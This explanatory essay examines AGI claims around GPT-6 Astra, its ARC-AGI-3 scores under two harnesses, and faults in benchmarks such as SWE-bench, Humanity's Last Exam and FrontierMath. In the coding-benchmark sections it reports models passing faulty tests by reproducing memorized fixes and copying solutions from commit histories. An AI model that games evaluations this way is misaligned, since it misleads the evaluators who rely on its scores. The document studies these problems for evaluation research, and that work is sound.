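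The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the newer bill faced long odds when its sponsors introduced it. It was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Democrats then won control of both houses in the midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters in the House, called for a ban on the first day of the new Congress. Unfinished bills expire when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs, and they could then specify which humans they mean.

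### Whether vague definitions serve the companies

Critics of the AI industry often suspect that companies keep these terms vague on purpose. Without a fixed threshold, a company can tell investors that it is close to AGI and tell a regulator or business partner that AGI is still far away, and nobody can prove either claim wrong.

The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI. In June 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI researchers had drafted a paper that defined five levels of general AI capability, and that some people involved saw the contract with Microsoft as an obstacle to publishing it. A published scale could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back for that reason. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it shouldn't settle why the paper wasn't published, but OpenAI did have the incentive it described as long as declaring AGI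 could end Microsoft's rights.

The filings are weaker evidence. Zuckerberg put "personal superintelligence for everyone in the world" into an earnings release, but Meta is the only one of the 515 index companies to have used such language in an annual report. Executives may be more careful when lawyers check every sentence, but most of these companies also have no reason to mention AGI to their investors because they aren't trying to build it, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 515.

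Companies can fairly point out that there is no agreed definition for them to adopt. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* calls superintelligence "a nebulous term without a clear-cut definition", and researchers have disagreed about it since the 1960s. Some executives also complain about the vocabulary. Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". A company that committed to one precise test would also risk choosing the wrong one, as the $100 billion threshold shows, and putting pressure on its own staff to train for the test.

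Still, the reply explains why companies use different definitions, but not why so many of the definitions leave out the tasks or the people. A company can say what it means without industry-wide agreement. Google DeepMind's researchers published percentiles in 2023, and Amodei described his system in enough detail that readers will be able to tell whether it has arrived. OpenAI has now proposed its own numerical measure, perplexity.

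Companies have good reason to want precise definitions in contracts and criminal law, where someone else can enforce them, though vague ones probably help in announcements and fundraising, where a wrong claim has few consequences. Microsoft could have lost its rights because of a term that OpenAI's board was free to interpret. The two companies later agreed to let a panel interpret it, which meant the decision might have gone against OpenAI, and then removed the term from their revenue deal. The Sanders and Casar bill creates a similar risk for AI developers, because "human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult or a genius, and a prosecutor might choose the average adult.

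## GPT-6 Astra and the claim of an "AGI era"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that the "AGI era" had begun. Astra had just scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games designed to measure how far AI lags behind people at learning something new. The same model scored 62.7% with different software around it. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, published both scores on launch day.

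### What Brockman said and what OpenAI wrote

*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He imagined people asking, in a couple of years, when AGI was created, and said "I think it might be about this model." Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* carries a blunter remark: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

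When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He had already called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays these remarks and concludes that AGI is now a marketing term that a company loses nothing by using. Days before the launch, Altman reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing ...", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. By contrast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so he also had a commercial interest in the claim.

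OpenAI was more careful in writing. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and says that it "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials do not formally claim AGI. The AGI claim therefore rests on one executive's spoken opinion, and he named no measurable threshold.

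According to *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, a report in the Swiss newspaper Blick, his argument was practical: a single system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, using the same interfaces as people. The launch post describes Astra helping to prove a new result about the gaps between prime numbers, filling out online forms and updating customer records. But the post's clearest comparison with people is on ARC-AGI-3.

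### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, designed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark based on his definition of intelligence as the efficient acquisition of new skills. In the two earlier versions, the test taker studied a few examples of a pattern and applied it to a new grid. The third version consists of games, which ARC Prize calls environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a March 2026 paper revised in April, gives the rules.

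The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. After each action the player receives a new picture, or a short sequence of pictures if something moves across the grid. Nothing changes while the player thinks. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned earlier. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", so a model can't get far by knowing facts.

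Players get no explanation of the controls or the goal. The prompt in the paper starts "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model is then told to reply with an action and that its entire reply will be carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize later changed the prompt, as it noted in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, so Astra may have received different wording. A player starting tu93, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, has to work out from coloured squares that there is a maze, what the guards do and where the level ends.

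ARC Prize counts an action only when the player does something to the game. Reasoning and tool calls don't count, so a model can think for an hour and then use one action. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, because a full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

There are 135 games. The public can play 25 of them, which have 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on AI agents that learn such games. ARC Prize keeps 55 for its prize competition and uses the other 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models. It made the private games harder than the public ones and different in kind, so that practising on the public games would help less.

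### The people in the baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, with one attempt at each game and no instructions. Staff prompted them to stop after 20 minutes on a game. Participants received $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458.

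ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. Most attempts still failed. Across the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, members of the public finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Completion rates varied widely, from all ten players of r11l to only two of the 14 players of bp35.

The human baseline that a model has to match on each level is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. momom2, a forum user who read the whole paper, objects that choosing the baseline this way guarantees a high human score. That is a fair criticism of the "100%" slogan, but the median successful player is also harder for a model to match than the median of everyone who tried.

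ARC Prize originally set a harder target, based on the second-best player on each level. It switched to the median player because one lucky run could set the standard for everyone. This change and a higher cap on level scores together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

### From actions to a percentage

The score for one level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model used. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions and the model needs 25. Then h/a is 0.8, and 0.8 squared is 0.64, so the model scores 64% for the level. With 40 actions it would score 25%. If it never finishes the level, it scores zero.

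The cap of 1.15 keeps a model from raising its whole average by finding a shortcut on one level. The paper gives the maximum as 115%, but squaring 1.15 gives about 132%. The discrepancy affects only how far a fast level can make up for a slow one, since no game can score more than 100%.

Later levels have more weight. In the paper's example of a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels and scores 64% on the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.64) / 15, or 88%. A model that fails the fifth level gets at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

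A model could score about 64% by winning every game with a quarter more actions than the baseline, or up to 67% by failing the last level of every five-level game. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that it won 62.7% of its games.

### One model, two scores

When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Two newer models scored lower that spring, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, Claude Opus 5 held the record at 30.2%. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%.

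ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model loses its hidden reasoning after each move and keeps only the visible notes it selects to carry forward. In one of Astra's notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing.

Both tests use the same model. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can continue.

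| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gain in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

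The adapter raised Astra's score by 36 to 81 percentage points, depending on the effort setting, and every adapter run was cheaper than its Standard counterpart. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score with the Standard harness.

If the model barely reasons at the setting in that row, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain there probably comes from how the adapter handles the conversation. ARC Prize reports no run with only one of the two features switched on, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

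ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare companies because every model gets the same minimal interface, with all the information it needs to win. A company's own adapter could raise the score through better memory software, even if the model was no better at learning games. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to win under the Standard conditions.

ARC Prize has some evidence for its suspicion of harnesses. Before the benchmark's release, it tested harnesses that researchers had developed using a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The harness made the model much better at some games but not at unfamiliar games in general.

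### Whether the memory is part of the model

OpenAI had argued for the adapter before Astra existed, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple games when it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction tripled Sol's scores. In one public game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

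The two settings are documented features that any developer can use, so it is reasonable to count them as part of the product. Unlike the Duke harness, they do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI, and retaining past reasoning does not reveal the rules of a game. ARC Prize predicted in its paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would eventually become part of the models that companies sell.

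The comparison with people also supports OpenAI. The people in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, whereas a model in the Standard harness loses any thought it doesn't write down. The model does have the advantage of written notes, since the people had no scratch pad. Still, a person who forgot every thought after each move would probably play much worse.

The case against OpenAI is about how it presented the score. Its launch table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web, which had repeated the comparison in its launch coverage, later said the like-for-like figures were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. A footnote in the launch post discloses that OpenAI changed two settings for Astra. But OpenAI had known since July that the same settings tripled Sol's scores, and it still left Sol's lower figure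 in the table.

The table may also overstate how far behind rival models are. Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2% in the table, but The Next Web reports that the model cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. It is unclear how much Nvidia tailored the harness to the games.

The Standard score is the right one for ranking Astra against other companies' models, but OpenAI used the adapter score to do this. The adapter score seems better for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize now publishes both.

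ARC Prize measured both scores, which makes them more trustworthy than figures that OpenAI produced alone. The Next Web, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in the launch post after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that the government review before the release was voluntary and did not amount to clearance, so it adds little to the credibility of OpenAI's figures.

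Outsiders can repeat part of the test, because ARC Prize has published its testing code and the 25 public games, and OpenAI sells access to Astra. But both headline scores come from the semi-private games, which outsiders can't get. A high score on the public games would prove little, because ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying moves people made.

### Fewer actions than the median player

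With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models learned to finish the games. These results are from the maximum-effort run, which scored 98.6%, and cover the levels Astra completed (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

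In one respect, the 96% figure understates how well Astra did, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. Ten people tried the public game ka59, for example. Three finished all seven levels, one finished six, one finished five, two finished only the first and three finished none. Even if they had played perfectly on every level they finished, their average score under ARC Prize's rules would have been at most 44%. So Astra is probably much further ahead of a random visitor to the testing centre than the 96% suggests.

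This result doesn't show that Astra plays better than the best people. ARC Prize also recorded the fewest actions anyone used on each level, but its report on Astra compares the model only with the median. The scores can't show this either, because the scoring rule gives no extra credit beyond the cap.

The people also had little reason to save actions. They earned $5 for finishing a game, however many actions they used, and they had limited time, so it made sense to press a key and see what happened. A model can think before each move for as long as its settings allow, and this thinking doesn't count against it. Astra may have needed fewer actions partly because it thought more per action.

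Astra cost far more per game than people did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Astra is "as efficient as a human" only if efficiency means the number of actions.

### The steps from the score to AGI

Brockman did not set out an argument that leads from ARC-AGI-3 to AGI. Someone who wanted to make one would need these premises:

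1. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.
2. A system with that score learns unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people do.
3. A system that learns unfamiliar games that efficiently can learn any other cognitive skill just as efficiently.
4. A system that can learn any cognitive skill as efficiently as people is AGI.

Premise 1 is true with the adapter.

Premise 2 is true if efficiency is measured by the number of actions, though this leaves out what the model practised before the test, which matters under Chollet's definition. ARC Prize believes that frontier models had, by accident or design, trained on a lot of material resembling the first two versions of its benchmark. Its evidence is that Gemini 3, a Google model, correctly matched numbers to the puzzles' colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't include that mapping. OpenAI could have trained Astra on thousands of similar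 games. There is no sign that it did, and the semi-private games differ enough from the public ones to make such training less useful, but nobody outside OpenAI can search the training data to rule it out.

Premise 3 is the weakest. ARC Prize itself describes the benchmark as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Someone learning to run a restaurant gets slow and confusing feedback, can't undo a bad month, and has to decide what success means. A score on games that most people play for less than ten minutes is weak evidence about that kind of learning.

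Premise 4 depends on how AGI is defined. It is close to ARC Prize's definition, under which AGI can acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But OpenAI's Charter requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, so the launch did not show whether Astra meets the Charter's definition.

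The definition of AGI that Gary Marcus helped write with Hendrycks and colleagues lists ten abilities. ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests one of them, on-the-spot reasoning, along with some visual processing and working memory. Full marks for all three would give a system an AGI score of 30%. The benchmark's games don't test long-term memory storage at all.

ARC Prize also rejects the conclusion, writing that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

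OpenAI's best reply is that its critics keep changing the standard for AGI. When ARC Prize published its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later a model beat the people in that dataset, and ARC Prize said the result did not prove AGI. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Most people would fail those tests, so a model could fail them and still be as capable as an ordinary person.

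The reply has some force, because ARC Prize hasn't said what result would be enough to prove AGI. But ARC Prize's position is consistent. A low score on games that ordinary people can learn shows that a system lacks some ability, but a system with a high score could still lack others. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the benchmark that saturation would not prove AGI.

OpenAI could instead rely on Brockman's practical argument about breadth, which doesn't depend on ARC-AGI-3, but the results in its own launch post don't clearly support that argument. On a broad index of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra completed 41.4% of the tasks on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office work. These figures don't include a human baseline, so they can't show that Astra falls short of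 people, but they suggest that its enormous gain on ARC-AGI-3 didn't extend to every kind of task.

### Scores since September

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% a day later. GPT-6.2 scored 100.00%. OpenAI launched it on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It is unclear which harness produced each score.

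The leading models score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3, but the benchmark still separates them from weaker ones. Every ARC-AGI-3 score listed between 7 October and 20 November was either above 97% or below 6%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. ARC Prize had noticed a similar split when it studied Astra, finding that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands how a game works.

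If Astra's 99.9% is proof of AGI, then at least one later OpenAI model must now count as AGI too, and there is little reason to exclude the Google and Anthropic models that score within three points of Astra.

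## Coding and mathematics tests with faulty or leaked questions

ARC Prize wrote its own games, so it could keep most of them private. SWE-bench, the best-known test of programming skill, takes its tasks from public software projects, so a model's training data may have included both the tasks and the answers. OpenAI released a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, and AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and urged other developers to stop too. By July, reviewers had found widespread errors in the coding test that OpenAI recommended instead, and in FrontierMath, a prominent test of advanced mathematics.

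### How SWE-bench Verified grades a repair

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses repairs that programmers had already made to 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Two sets of hidden tests check the result, and the model gets credit only if every test passes. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after the original repair. Tests in the second set pass both before and after that repair, so they catch changes that break something else.

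Most of the problems come from the first set of tests, which programmers wrote to check one particular repair. A different repair that is just as good can fail them. OpenAI knew this in 2024, when it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 that became SWE-bench Verified.

The engineers who originally screened SWE-bench Verified missed many faulty tasks. The highest score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was because of the models or the tasks. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults.

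The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the issue never mentioned. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests look for a function named "get_annotation", so a model that fixes the problem but gives its function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the task described. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original programmer fixed all three at once. Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

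### What a score above 84% suggests

Of the 138 audited tasks, 82 were faulty. Those 82 make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a programmer who failed them and solved all the rest would score 83.6%.

A model that scores 95% has passed 475 tasks. At most 418 of these are tasks not known to be faulty, so it must also have passed at least 57 faulty ones, where a correct repair normally fails. To pass those, it needed information that the issue didn't contain, and the most worrying possibility is that it had memorized the original repair.

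There is evidence that models pass faulty tests by recalling a project's code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the recollection that Django, the project being tested, had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the total score, slightly more than the record had risen in six months.

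OpenAI also tested directly whether models had memorized the tasks. It had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three models reproduced parts of the original repairs or task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one repair when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them while questioning the models, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can adjust the scores for it.

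A model could score above 84% without remembering the answers. It might guess the name "get_annotation", which is fairly obvious for a function that gets annotations, and a thorough programmer might notice the other two SymPy bugs while fixing the first. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some of them are passable. A model might also find the fix during the test if its copy of the project includes later changes. A few lucky guesses would be enough to reach 85%, but guesswork alone seems unlikely to explain a score of 95%.

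### The recommended replacement

OpenAI suggested that developers use SWE-bench Pro, a test built by the data company Scale AI, until better tests existed. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The best score on that set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark as well. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

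If 30% of the tasks rejected correct work, a solver that failed all of them could score at most 70%, but the record is 80.3%. This is partly because some tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes, which helps the model. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Without those tasks, about 25% of the benchmark is still broken, so a solver that failed all the broken tasks could score at most about 75%.

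The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests the industry uses, so its audits deserve some suspicion. But the tasks in both are public, so anyone who reads Python can check the Pylint and SymPy examples.

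### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* has a similar problem for a different reason. The 2025 paper of the same name describes 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, with multiple-choice or short answers that a computer can mark. The organisers accepted a question only if the best models of the time failed to answer it correctly.

This rule lets in sound, hard questions, but also easy questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have wrong keys. The models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the organisers discard those and keep 190. The models also correctly answer the 50 faulty questions, but their answers don't match the key, so those questions look hard and stay in. The exam now has 240 questions, and 21% of them have wrong keys, up from 5%.

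In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used one of its own agents to search the literature and asked outside experts to review answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The exam's creators later checked a health-focused subset and found an error rate of 18%.

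These errors affect the overall score less than the headlines suggested. Thirty per cent of the 321 chemistry and biology questions is about 96, or 4% of the exam. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, so these errors explain only a small part of what it missed. The same error rate may not hold for history or linguistics.

FrontierMath had many more errors. Epoch AI developed it with more than 60 mathematicians and announced it in November 2024, when the leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. The first three tiers run from hard undergraduate problems to the exploratory research of an early doctoral student. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, which has 50 research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. A model can run Python code while it works on a problem, and then submits a short program that returns its answer, such as a whole number or a formula.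 A computer compares that answer with the author's, so if the author made a mistake, a model that gets the problem right scores zero on it.

OpenAI noticed more errors in Epoch AI's FrontierMath than it had expected, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch then had two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, search for suspect problems, and mathematicians checked each one. A May 2026 notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a second version on 12 June, and the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

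When AI models do the first search for errors, they are probably better at spotting a wrong answer that differs from their own than one that matches it, so errors that lower models' scores are easier to find than errors that raise them. The mathematicians could reject false alarms, but they may not have looked closely at problems that neither model flagged.

### Who paid for FrontierMath, and what OpenAI could see

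OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. Epoch can test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which it didn't have when it announced the benchmark. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model in December 2024, with a FrontierMath score of about 25%, against a previous best of about 2%. Epoch then named OpenAI as its funder, but didn't explain who owned the problems and who could see them until January 2025. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which gave that explanation, also admitted that Epoch could have told contributors all along that an AI company was paying. Many of them had believed that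 only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems that it would receive without solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such a promise. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, its staff could still have used the problems to choose between versions of a model, which would raise the score.

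Epoch withheld a larger share of the problems in Tier 4, where OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. Comparing a model's scores on those 28 and the other 20 gives a direct test for leaks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. On the lower tiers, the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, 52% against 42%. Neither difference is statistically significant. With so few problems, a small leak could go undetected, but a large one would produce the opposite of the Tier 4 result.

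Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which is 40 of the 41 problems Epoch uses for scoring. The corrected set has 43 problems, but Epoch made two of them public. Epoch also removed seven problems from Tier 4, so at least 13 of the 20 it had withheld remain, and Astra failed at most one of those. Leaked solutions can't explain that unless OpenAI got access to the withheld problems with the new version.

Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and access on the benchmark's page, though OpenAI still has exclusive access to its share of the problems. On its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch offers any company the programs that check solutions to a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, for a fee, and promises not to give anyone exclusive access.

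### Measuring the wrong thing

A benchmark can lack construct validity, meaning that it measures the wrong ability, even if its answer key is correct and no model has seen its questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A team of 29 experts read the papers and recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded.

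About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something with a vague or disputed definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, meaning the creators used whatever questions were easy to get. One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam for students without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

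Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators define the ability they want to measure, test only that ability, and choose tasks that represent it. They also recommend acknowledging the limits of reused data, preparing for contamination, using statistics to compare models, analyzing the models' errors, and explicitly arguing that the test is valid.

SWE-bench Verified is meant to measure software engineering, but its tasks are repairs to 12 Python projects. Professional engineers also decide what to build, talk to users and maintain code for years. Even a perfect, legitimate score would show only that a model can fix well-described bugs in a familiar kind of project.

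A subtler problem with FrontierMath is that it marks only the final answer, so models can get credit for shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the intended work. Searching the literature is a research skill, but not the one the author meant to test. Other models have found numerical shortcuts. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved by AI, and said Astra's solution, unlike earlier attempts, was close to his own.

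| Fault | Usual effect | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key or unfair test | score too low, or too high if the test is lax | the first version of FrontierMath | experts recheck questions, including ones that models pass |
| Contamination | score too high | SWE-bench Verified | compare scores on old and new questions, or on seen and withheld ones |
| Saturation | top models look equal | FrontierMath Tier 4 | check whether gaps between models exceed chance |
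| Test of the wrong thing | score is accurate, but the conclusion is too broad | bug fixes presented as software engineering | compare scores with results in real work |

The statistical advice matters most near the top of a scale. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 97.6% on Tier 4 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%, which is 40 problems against 36. Suppose Astra solved everything Fable 5.1 did, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved any of those four problems, and the same model would solve all four one time in eight. Researchers usually want a probability below one in 20 before they call a difference real.

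### Gains on new and corrected tests

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that models still show progress after a test is corrected. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

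These scores come from two versions of the test, so the corrections account for some of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%, the last record mentioned here on the old version, was 18 problems out of 48. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were among those 48, only 29 were sound, and its score on the sound ones could have been as high as 62%. The models of July 2025 had together solved three problems, which is 10% of 29, so the rise to 97.6% is still very large after the same adjustment.

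At Astra's launch, OpenAI also reported scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. Because models might have read about older flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, on which it reports 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. Astra's perfect score was therefore a poor guide to how it handles new flaws, though the new flaws may also have been harder. Astra's lead over Sol was larger on the new flaws than on the old ones.

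The reply therefore answers the charge that the gains are mostly due to leaked answers or marking errors, at least in mathematics. It doesn't establish construct validity, meaning that the tests measure the ability they are supposed to measure, because correcting an answer key doesn't change the kind of question asked. Astra solved two of a set of 68 unsolved problems that require full proofs. A gain in one field also doesn't carry over to all the others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* combines many tests into separate indexes and gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

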